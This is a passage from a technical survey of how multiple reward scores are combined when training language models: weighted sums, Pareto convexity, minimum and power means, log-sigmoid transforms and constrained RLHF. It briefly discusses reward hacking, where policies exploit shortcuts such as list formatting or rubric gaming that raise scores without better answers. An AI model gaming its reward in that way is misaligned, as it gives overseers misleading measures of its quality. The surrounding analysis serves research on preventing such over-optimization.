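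Researchers in engineering design knew about this problem long before language models were trained on rewards. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, call it well known that varying the weights reaches all parts of the Pareto front only if the front is convex, and they give a geometrical argument for this. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, brought the problem to reinforcement learning with three test problems whose fronts are known. They recommend systems that produce a set of policies approximating the front. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, report that in environments with discrete actions and observations, it is often difficult to approximate the front accurately with scalarisation functions.

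### Do weighted sums "provably fail" for language models?

Lu and colleagues use this result to argue for adjusting the coefficients during language model training. They write that fixed coefficients "provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". They think this problem is especially serious for language models, because random sampling makes the relation between a network's parameters and its scores highly non-linear.

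The theorem is correct, but it applies only if the front is non-convex. For average scores, random sampling has the opposite effect to the one Lu and colleagues describe. The average score of a policy π on criterion k is

J_k(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r_k(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Given two policies π₁ and π₂, a third can follow π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. Its average score on every criterion is

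λ · J_k(π₁) + (1 − λ) · J_k(π₂)

Every point on the line segment between two attainable points is also attainable, so the average scores of all possible policies form a convex set.

Every Pareto-optimal point therefore maximises some weighted sum. No attainable point is better than a Pareto-optimal point on all criteria, so the attainable points and the points that would be better on all criteria form two convex sets that don't overlap. A straight line (or a plane, with more criteria) can always separate two such sets, and its slope gives the coefficients. None of the coefficients can be negative, because the better points extend without limit towards higher scores on each criterion. In the example, a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both criteria, so C is Pareto-optimal among the three answers but not among the policies.

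The non-linear relation between parameters and scores doesn't change this. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and gives A with probability σ(θ) and B otherwise. Its average scores, σ(θ) and 1 − σ(θ), are curved functions of θ, but all the attainable points lie on the straight line between A and B. The shape of the front depends only on which scores the network can reach. A complicated relation can make the best policy hard to find, but this can happen with a non-linear reward too. Lu and colleagues' other reason for changing the coefficients is that models learn some criteria faster than others, which doesn't depend on the shape of the front.

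Weighted sums can fail to pick out a compromise on a convex front with flat edges. With coefficients of 0.5 each, every mixture of A and B has an average weighted score of 0.5, so the sum can't single out the even mixture. With 0.51 and 0.49, always giving A is best. A developer who changed the coefficients gradually would see the policy jump between always giving A and always giving B.

With many prompts, the jump is usually less abrupt. Suppose there are ten prompts, each with a long and a short answer. The short answer always gains 0.5 for brevity, but it loses 0.1 for thoroughness on the first prompt, 0.2 on the second, and so on up to 1.0 on the tenth. With equal coefficients, the short answer wins on the first four prompts, ties on the fifth and loses on the rest. Raising the coefficient for brevity switches one prompt after another to the short answer, so the average scores move along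 the front in small steps. This happens even if the policy always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A long flat edge on the front would require many prompts with the same rate of exchange between the criteria.

### Limited networks and best-of-N selection

The convexity argument requires that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, but a real network can represent only some of them. Suppose an answer has two parts, each written in a thorough or a brief style, and a simple policy chooses the thorough style with probability p for each part independently. Two thorough parts score (1, 0), two brief parts score (0, 1), and an inconsistent answer scores (0, 0). As p varies, the average scores (p², (1 − p)²) trace the inward-bending curve √x + √y = 1. With p = 0.5 the policy averages (0.25, 0.25). No other policy of this kind is better on both criteria, yet every weighted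 sum is highest at p = 0 or p = 1.

A policy that remembered its first choice could always match the styles and reach (0.5, 0.5). Language models choose each token based on what they have already written, so this limit doesn't apply to them, but a small network might have subtler ones. A developer can get around any such limit by keeping two trained policies and choosing between them at random for each request. This makes every point on the line between them attainable, but requires storing both. None of the experiments on language models described so far shows that a front was non-convex because of the network's limits.

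Best-of-N selection is different because it picks one answer from a finite list. If the list contains A, B and C, selecting by a weighted sum can never return C. Suppose the policy draws four samples, each equally likely to be A, B or C. With equal coefficients, the user receives C only if all four samples are C, which happens 1.2% of the time. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, C outranks B but not A, so the user receives C 19% of the time. With the minimum rule, C wins whenever it is among the samples, which happens 80% of the time. Drawing more samples makes the weighted sum less likely to return C. With 16 samples, even coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 return it only about 0.15% of the time.

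### What the KL penalty does to the compromise

Training with a KL penalty never removes C entirely, because the factor exp(r/β) in the earlier formula for the best policy is never zero. With equal coefficients, A and B each have a reward of 0.5 and C has 0.45. If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third and β is 0.1, the factor is e^5 ≈ 148 for both A and B, and e^4.5 ≈ 90 for C. The best policy therefore gives C a probability of 90 / (148 + 148 + 90), or about 23%.

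| | C's share with the equally weighted sum | C's share with the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 32% | 44% |
| β = 0.1 | 23% | 98% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.3% | nearly 100% |

Equal coefficients favour C most, because moving them apart raises the factor for one of the other two answers by more than it lowers the factor for the second. With any weighted sum, C therefore becomes rarer than it was in the reference policy, and the penalty only limits how much rarer.

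The penalty settles the tie between A and B by keeping them in the ratio they had in the reference policy when their rewards are equal. If the reference policy gives A eight times as often as B, so does the trained one, even with equal coefficients. The developer can correct this by changing the coefficients, but with a weak penalty the adjustment has to be very precise. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, their ratio goes from 1:9 to 9:1 as the coefficient for thoroughness rises from 0.39 to 0.61. With β = 0.01, the same change happens between 0.489 and 0.511.

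### Average scores or each user's answer?

A policy that randomises evenly between A and B has better average scores than one that always gives C, but half the users get an exhaustive answer that is far too long, and the other half get a short one that leaves out nearly everything. Which policy is better depends on whether one applies the aggregation rule before or after averaging the scores.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguish two criteria. The scalarised expected return averages each score over all answers and then applies the rule to the averages. The expected scalarised return applies the rule to each answer and then averages the results. With the minimum rule, the two disagree:

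| | Average scores | Minimum of the average scores | Average of each answer's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A or B, with equal probability | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether we average first or add the criteria first, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So a weighted sum can't express a preference for C over the mixture.

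The appropriate criterion depends on what the scores measure. A company that pays for computing by the token cares about the average length, so a long answer to one user can offset a short answer to another. But a thorough answer to one patient doesn't help another patient whose answer about a medicine was too short to be useful. The same reward may include some scores that can be offset across users and others that can't.

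A related open question, listed in Smith and colleagues' essay on multi-objective reinforcement learning, is whether to apply a non-linear function to the individual rewards or to the Q-values, which are an agent's estimates of the total future reward from each action. A commenter on the essay considers both options valid but notes that they lead to different behaviour, and that transforming the rewards makes an agent more averse to risk.

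### What a single reward can express

A developer who cares about each answer can use a non-linear rule in ordinary training by making, say, the minimum of an answer's scores its reward. A non-linear rule about average scores can't always be turned into a reward for single answers. For example, the minimum of the average scores is 0 for a policy that always gives A, 0 for one that always gives B, and 0.5 for an even mixture of the two. But under any reward for single answers, the mixture earns the average of A's reward and B's, so it can't rank above both of the other policies as it should.

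Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for an agent that acts in a series of steps. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. They ask when one such reward can rank all policies in the same order as a given rule about the policies' average scores, and prove that this is possible only if some weighted sum of the original rewards gives that order. Apart from degenerate cases, it is impossible for:

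- the minimum of the average scores;
- a strict order of priority among the averages;
- the number of averages that reach their thresholds;
- one average maximised on condition that another reaches a threshold.

The theorem is about the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate note that if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward will make it come out best. They consider the whole ranking more informative because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

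Their second theorem concerns risk. An agent might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, no Markovian reward can reproduce such a function of the total. If a new reward ranks all possible courses of events as the old one does, its total must be the old total multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. (The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, meaning that a reward one step later counts at least half as much.)

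Skalse and Abate describe an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way. There, a reward can produce any transformation of the total. Writing an answer has this structure, since the text so far records every earlier choice. Skalse and Abate see little practical value in the exception, because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. That objection is weaker for language models, because a reward model reads the finished answer, so a developer can apply a logarithm or a minimum to its scores without knowing anything else. Skalse and Abate's first theorem still applies to rules about averages.

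Some of these rules are nevertheless trainable with a different algorithm. If U is a differentiable function of the average scores, Skalse and Abate propose following its gradient directly. By the chain rule,

∇U = (∂U/∂J₁) · ∇J₁ + … + (∂U/∂J_K) · ∇J_K

Each step therefore uses a weighted sum, but the coefficients change with the policy. If U is the product J₁ · J₂ and the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8, so the criterion with the lower average gets four times the weight. In the example with A, B and C, the product of the averages is highest for the even mixture of A and B. This procedure can therefore reach that mixture, which lies on the flat edge and is not the unique maximum of any weighted sum with fixed coefficients, but it would still not choose C.

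### Is a scalar reward enough?

A dispute in 2021 was partly about these limits. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment could account for intelligence and might produce artificial general intelligence. They wrote that a scalar (single-number) reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They treated multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions wouldn't usually generalise.

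In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a scalar reward may suffice for some abilities, such as imitation, but deny that it suffices in general. They describe a single reward as the special case of a list of rewards with one entry. They also point out that no weighted sum favours a solution in an inward-bending part of the front, and that a scalar can't represent a strict order of priority.

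Both mathematical objections depend on the setting. The front of average scores has no inward-bending parts if the policy can randomise freely. A scalar can also represent a strict priority when the scores take only a few values. If safety and brevity are whole numbers from 0 to 10, 11 · safety + brevity always ranks the safer answer first, because one point of safety outweighs any possible difference in brevity. But a scalar cannot represent a strict priority over average scores. A policy that loses 0.01 points of safety on average and gains 0.2 points of brevity scores 0.09 higher on this sum, although a strict priority for average safety would rank it lower.

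Silver and co-authors' statement about risk has similar limits. It is true for a reward on finished answers, but Skalse and Abate's second theorem shows that it is false for Markovian rewards in general. A reader told Smith and colleagues that their approach was ordinary training with a more complicated formula. That is likewise true for formulas applied to single answers, but not for formulas applied to averages.

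Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments don't depend on the shape of the front. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change. It can also detect unfamiliar trade-offs. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, for example, a system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could detect that it hasn't learned the right trade-off, and then request human input or shut down. Such a system needs separate scores even if its final decision uses a weighted sum.

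### How few policies cover all the coefficients

A developer who settles for weighted sums has infinitely many sets of coefficients to choose from, but one policy can be nearly the best for many of them. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small portfolio of policies such that, for every set of coefficients, at least one policy earns close to the highest achievable total, including any KL penalty.

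The PALM algorithm lays a grid over the possible coefficients but skips training a policy for most of the points. It can do this because the highest achievable total is a convex function of the coefficients. Suppose the best policies for two sets of coefficients achieve totals of 0.8 and 0.6. No policy can then achieve more than 0.7 for the set halfway between them. If one of the two existing policies already achieves 0.68 there, a new policy could add at most 0.02, so PALM can skip training one. Finally, it removes policies that the others make redundant.

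| | Criteria | Sets of coefficients in the grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Chat assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for the mathematics and HelpSteer tasks. For the other two tasks, they combined existing policies while generating each answer. The HelpSteer criteria are four of ArmoRM's 19 outputs, chosen because they overlap little. When Kim and colleagues tested the same five policies on weighted sums of all 19 outputs, the results were only moderately worse, presumably because many of the outputs rise and fall together.

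These numbers are far below what the theory guarantees. The proven limit on the size of a portfolio for d criteria is

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

where smaller values of μ and α mean a closer approximation. For two criteria with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this allows about 557 policies. The small portfolios are therefore an experimental finding about these tasks, and "highest achievable" here means the highest total that the training or decoding method reached.

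PALM's portfolios generally had smaller worst-case losses than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random coefficients, though PALM had to obtain more policies before choosing which to keep. One prompt in the safety task asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 gave almost the same answer as the one with 0 and 1. The policy PALM chose, with about 0.7 and 0.3, answered differently from both extremes. Evenly spaced coefficients can therefore waste training runs on nearly identical policies.

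A portfolio of policies that covers every set of coefficients may still leave out compromises that people want. In the example with A, B and C and no KL penalty, a policy that always gives A and another that always gives B are enough to cover every set, because one or the other is exactly optimal for any weighted sum. But a user who wanted C would not get it from either policy.

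## What can replace the weighted sum, and at what cost?

The user who wanted the balanced answer C could get it if the developer based each answer's reward on its lower score. Using the lower score is one of several rules under which a high score on one criterion can't fully make up for a low score on another. These rules require more information from the scores than a weighted sum does, and the developer has to supply some of it.

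### A zero point for every criterion

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. This doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks answers, but it can change the ranking under a non-linear rule. Suppose two answers score (3, 1) and (2, 2) for correctness and clarity. Ranking by the minimum score puts the second answer ahead, 2 to 1. If the correctness model scored every answer 5 points lower, it would fit the annotators' comparisons equally well, but the scores would be (−2, 1) and (−3, 2), and the first answer would be ahead, −2 to −3.

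The developer therefore has to attach each scale to something. One option is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, so that zero means "as good as the reference". Another is to collect absolute labels. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a training method with one model that scores helpfulness and another, the cost model, that scores harmfulness. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the loss for the cost model c is

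−log σ(c(a) − c(b)) − log σ(s_a · c(a)) − log σ(s_b · c(b))

where a is the less safe of two answers, and s is 1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, so adding 5 to every cost would now increase the loss on safe answers.

### Switches and vetoes

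A switch uses one score until it reaches a threshold τ and then changes to another:

R = r_safe if r_safe < τ, and r_help otherwise

A switch between safety and helpfulness rewards makes helpfulness count only once an answer is safe enough. Llama 2, a family of open chat models that Meta released in 2023, used this kind of switch with a separate reward model for each criterion.

When the reward switches from the safety score to the helpfulness score at a threshold τ, making an answer safer can lower its reward. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.15. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, its reward drops to 0.05. Adding τ to the helpfulness score prevents this, because every answer that passes the threshold then gets at least 0.15. However, safety beyond the threshold still adds nothing to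 the reward, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to leave a margin for errors in the safety score.

A rule that only checks whether an answer passes also gives the same reward for safety scores of 0.01 and 0.14, so training gets no signal until some answers cross the threshold. The switch avoids this by using the safety score itself as the reward below τ.

A veto cancels the whole reward when an answer breaks a rule. *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for revising rubrics during training, uses

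R = (rubric score) · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_n

where each s is 1 if the answer respects a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints target ways of gaming the rubric, and one violation brings the reward to zero. The paper adds that similar vetoes worked in earlier rubric methods, one of which is Huang and co-authors' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025).

In a weighted sum, an answer that fails an essential criterion can outscore one that meets it, even if that criterion has a large coefficient. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the instructions for writing rubrics define an "essential" item as one whose omission invalidates the answer, but they require a weight for every item. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assigns fixed coefficients to hard and soft criteria. Suppose a hard criterion has a coefficient of 3 and each of five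 soft criteria has a coefficient of 1. An answer that fails the hard criterion but meets all the soft ones earns 5 of 8 points, while one that meets the hard criterion and only one soft criterion earns 4. Meeting the hard criterion guarantees a higher score than failing it only if its coefficient is larger than all the others combined.

With vetoes, a single mistake by the judge can reduce a good answer's reward to zero. If an answer has to pass ten checks and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation on each, about 40% of faultless answers get zero reward. Under GRPO, the policy also learns nothing from a group in which every answer breaks a rule, because all the rewards are zero. The rubric score must not be negative, because breaking a rule would then raise the reward, for example from −3 to 0.

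### The minimum and softer versions of it

The minimum,

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

treats an answer as only as good as its worst quality. Besides ignoring improvements on everything else, it passes on the error of whichever score happens to be lowest. Suppose an answer truly deserves 0 on each of ten criteria, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten scores is then about −1.5 on average. Another answer that deserves −1 on one criterion and 3 on the other nine has a lowest score of about −1 on average. The noisy minimum will therefore usually favour the second answer, although its true minimum is lower. Averaging ten scores would reduce the error instead.

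Softer versions let the other scores count a little. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, tests one that averages the scores with larger coefficients for the lower ones:

R = Σ p_i · r_i, with p_i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The temperature T sets how strongly the lowest score dominates. The formula isn't monotonic in every score, as Williams requires a rule to be. With T = 1, an answer that scores (0, 1) earns 0.27, but an answer that scores (0, 3) earns only 0.14, because the higher score's coefficient shrinks faster than the score grows. A policy could therefore earn more by getting worse at something it does well.

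The same is true of another rule he tests, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If the multiple is 1, the scores (0, 1) give a reward of 0.25 and (0, 3) give −0.75. Coste and colleagues used this rule for several models of one criterion, where disagreement is a sign of error, but scores for different criteria can differ without any of them being wrong.

A better soft minimum is

R = −T · log(exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_K/T))

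which rises with every score and approaches the true minimum as T shrinks. With T = 1, it gives −0.31 for (0, 1) and −0.05 for (0, 3).

### Products and power means

The geometric mean multiplies K scores and takes the K-th root:

R = (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_K)^(1/K)

If the reward is the product of the scores, doubling any score doubles the reward, so an extra point adds the most on the criterion with the lowest score. Changing a criterion's units doesn't affect the ranking, since multiplying its scores by 10 multiplies every answer's product by 10. But shifting its zero point can change the ranking. Two answers with scores of (1, 4) and (2, 2.5) have products of 4 and 5. Adding 10 to the first criterion's scores changes the products to 44 and 30, which reverses the ranking. Negative scores are a worse problem, because an answer that scores −3 on both criteria gets the same product, 9, as an answer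 that scores 3 on both.

The power mean contains several of these rules as special cases. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, write it as

R = (α₁ · r₁^p + … + α_K · r_K^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

for positive scores and coefficients α that add up to 1. The exponent p determines how far one criterion can compensate for another. With two equal coefficients, an uneven answer and a balanced one compare as follows:

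| p | Rule | Scores 9 and 1 | Scores 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | | 4 | 4 |
| close to 0 | Geometric mean | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 |
| towards −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 4 |

The ranking changes at p = 0.5, so a developer needs a reason for choosing one exponent over another. Xiong and Singh suggest that preference data could determine p but leave the method to future work.

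For any finite p, ranking answers by the power mean is the same as ranking them by a sum of transformed scores, so power means can express only the additive preferences described earlier. They can express a dislike of uneven answers, but not the confident-answer preference. The minimum can't express the confident-answer preference either, because raising a score never lowers the minimum.

### Saturation and interaction terms in rubrics

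A rubric can express that preference with a term for a pair of criteria:

R = Σ w_i · s_i + Σ u_ij · s_i · s_j

Here s_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. A positive u_ij adds extra reward when an answer meets both criteria, as the extra term for correct and confident answers did. A negative one avoids double-counting overlapping criteria, such as "names the dose" and "gives the dose in milligrams". As before, someone has to work out which pairs matter.

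Saturation means that, past some point, further success on a criterion adds little reward. The simplest form is a cap. If five items concern style, the developer can give credit for at most two of them, so that good style can't make up for a missing fact. The developer has to set the cap at the right level, because the policy gets no reward for improving beyond it.

*Focal Reward* (2026) instead estimates saturation during training, by measuring how well the policy already does on each criterion, especially in its best answers, so that training can focus on criteria with room for improvement. The paper proves that you can't tell how saturated a criterion is from the differences between answers' scores. If four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on a criterion, adding 0.6 to each leaves every difference unchanged, but the lower scores mean the policy mostly fails and the higher scores mean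 it mostly succeeds. The method therefore needs a judge that gives absolute scores.

### The probability of being good on every criterion

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive a rule for combining rewards by starting from a stated goal instead of picking a curve. (This is a different group from the ArmoRM team.) They call an answer good on a criterion if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an answer is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its score and r_ref is the reference answer's score.

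Their goal is a policy that gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is what one would get by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only answers that turn out to be good. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), as explained at the start. The two expressions agree when R is the logarithm of the probability:

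R = log σ(r − r_ref)

With several criteria, the goal is an answer that is good on all of them. If the verdicts on the criteria are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

R = log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂) + … + log σ(z_K), with z_k = r_k − r_k,ref

Take two answers with the same raw total:

| Scores above the reference | Raw sum | Good on the first | Good on the second | Good on both | Transformed sum |
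|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 2 | 98% | 12% | 12% | −2.15 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 73% | 73% | 53% | −0.63 |

If both answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 1, training on the raw sum leaves them equally likely, while training on the transformed sum makes the balanced answer 4.6 times as likely as the other.

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the probability that the answer is not good on that criterion. This slope acts as a coefficient that changes with the answer. For the uneven answer, the slopes are 0.018 and 0.88, so a small improvement on the second criterion counts about 49 times as much as one on the first. For the balanced answer, the slopes are equal.

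The curve is useful even with one criterion. Suppose judges would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart, so the larger shift would mostly reflect noise. PAR, the method by Fu and colleagues that did well against WARM, uses the same preference probability without the logarithm. Its reward is nearly flat far below the reference as well as far above it, whereas the log-sigmoid is close to a straight line far below.

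### Assumptions behind the log-sigmoid rule

The derivation requires independence only for a given prompt and answer. Helpful answers may tend to be more harmful overall, but for any particular answer, learning the verdict on helpfulness must not change the probability that it is judged harmful. Separate reward models don't provide enough information to check this. If an answer has a 70% chance of being good on each of two criteria, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and the formula gives 49%. If the two criteria measure the same thing, the true figure is 70%, so near-duplicates count twice here too.

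The rule has no coefficients. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in them and set priorities with the reference points instead. Lowering a criterion's reference point makes that criterion saturate sooner, and training then concentrates on the others. If a reference point is far too high, nearly all answers fall on the straight part of the curve, where the rule is again the raw sum.

In the single-criterion tests, they used a stock reply such as "I can't answer that" as the harmlessness reference. A refusal is not a useful standard for helpfulness, so for that criterion they sampled 64 answers to each prompt, trained a model to predict the mean and spread of the scores, and set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile. When they combined the two criteria, they lowered the references to the median for both in best-of-N selection and to the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement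 learning.

### Experiments with the log-sigmoid rule

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models of 220 million parameters on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used PPO to train a small version of the language model PaLM 2, and evaluated it with a larger reward model that it never trained on. An answer counted as a win if it scored above the original policy's median on both criteria.

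The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, with helpfulness coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. It did so even when the policy had moved little from the original model, where reward hacking could explain little of the difference. The two scores of a typical answer were also closer together with the transformed sum. When the policy moved further, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap between the two methods became much larger.

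In tests with one criterion, the transformation reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Part of the benefit for combined rewards may therefore come from limiting very high scores in general, but the comparison included no other rule with such a limit. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their biases. The definition of a win also matches what the transformed sum is built to maximise.

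In another test, on helpfulness alone, the reference point and the curve were both necessary. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the curve with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score.

### Limits on average scores

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how much helpfulness is worth one unit of harm. *Safe RLHF* therefore maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit d on average cost:

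maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ d

Training replaces the limit d on the average cost E[c] with a penalty, λ · (E[c] − d), and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ as it goes. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, so that harm is penalized more heavily, and falls when the cost is below the limit, though never below zero.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, a full one with r = 1 and c = 1 and a cautious one with r = 0 and c = −1. With β = 1, training makes the full answer exp(1 − 2λ) times as likely as the cautious one. If the limit is d = 0, the two answers must be equally likely, which requires λ = 0.5. If the limit is d = −0.8, the full answer can appear at most 10% of the time, which requires λ = 1.6.

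Once λ has settled, the policy is the best one for the weighted sum r − λc. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives this for any number of limits, with one multiplier for each. At least with a KL penalty, then, a weighted sum can produce any policy that a constraint on averages produces, and the constraint serves to find the coefficient that meets a target. In a small test, the policy chose between two given answers to each prompt to maximise a learned safety score while keeping average helpfulness at or above −0.647. On the training data, helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648 and safety from −1.90 to −1.60. On test data helpfulness was −0.629, so the limit held there too.

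The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. In the example with d = 0, half of the answers are harmful, yet the constraint is satisfied exactly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists stricter successors, including one that requires the limit to hold with high probability and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

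*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that begins only past the threshold. Applied to each answer, such a penalty has the form

R = r − λ · max(0, c − d)

Here a very safe answer gets no extra reward, so it can't offset a harmful one. But λ no longer adjusts itself, and if it is too small, an answer's helpfulness can still outweigh its harm.

Constrained training also takes more work. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points to the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which proposes a rival method, calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than ordinary training because the policy and the multiplier change at the same time.

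*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) uses constraints to counter reward hacking. The limits are "proxy points", the reward levels beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains one version, in which the policy stays close to the original model while bringing each reward to its proxy point. Each reward has a multiplier between −1 and 1, and a negative multiplier pushes the reward back down after it overshoots. The 2025 paper reimplemented the method with one reward model and clipped the multipliers, because the original formula for limiting them made them react too slowly. Finding the proxy point first required training policies without a KL penalty to see where a trusted "gold" model's scores began to fall. A developer who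 has such a model for every criterion could also use it to choose a stopping point for other methods.

### Reaching a non-linear goal through weighted sums

Training on a new rule normally requires a new run whenever the exponent or the coefficients change. Xiong and Singh avoid this by turning the power mean into a series of weighted sums. They first define a target set, which contains every combination of average scores whose power mean is at least c. For the minimum and c = 0.5, the set contains every point where both averages are at least 0.5. The algorithm then looks for the policy whose average scores, minus the KL penalty, are closest to this set:

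1. Find the best policy for the current coefficients.
2. Average its scores with those of the earlier policies.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set.
4. Use the direction from the average to that point as the new coefficients, and repeat.

If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the nearest point in the target set is (0.5, 0.5). The shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, so the next weighted sum has proportional coefficients of 1/3 and 2/3. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, only the second criterion falls short, so its coefficient is 1 and the other is 0. This works because the target set and the set of attainable averages are both convex, so a weighted sum always gives a correct direction toward the target set.

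The theory bounds how much further the resulting policy can be from the target than the best possible policy is. With a fixed dataset, one part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and another with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the second part. The proof assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover those features well. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is little help in estimating how many comparisons a real system needs.

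The guarantee applies to average scores, so the algorithm can still return the earlier mixture of A and B even when its goal is the minimum. Without a KL penalty, the first round might return A. The score on the second criterion is then too low, so the second round returns B. Their average of (0.5, 0.5) is in the target set, even though no user gets C.

In the experiments, Xiong and Singh started from Llama 2 7B and trained one policy each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They combined these by multiplying next-token probabilities and used seven rounds to find the coefficients, without further training. The table shows the distance from the target set for p = 0.5, where lower is better:

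| Coefficients for harmless and helpful | Projection | Soup | Product with the same coefficients | Trained directly on the power mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.971 | 0.808 | 0.555 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 1.314 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.153 | 1.137 | 1.526 |

The projection method clearly performs best here, but for harmlessness and humour it practically tied with the ordinary product for three of five sets of coefficients. Its result is itself a product of policies, so someone could match it by searching for good coefficients by hand, but the method makes that search efficient.

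The poor results in the last column are weak evidence against direct training. A power mean with p = 0.5 is undefined for negative scores, so Xiong and Singh replaced these with zero. A policy then gets no reward for raising a negative score until it becomes positive, which they suggest caused the failure. Subtracting a suitable reference and applying a smooth positive function would have preserved the reward for these improvements, although they call replacing negative scores with zero the only reasonable approach.

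They also compared their projection method with an older one, which trains a policy directly to maximise the minimum score. They report that projection performs better, but the results are mixed. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower score was 0.034 with projection and −0.135 with direct training. For harmlessness and humour, direct training did slightly better, with a lower score of 1.146 compared with 1.097 for projection.

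### Does the choice of rule matter in practice?

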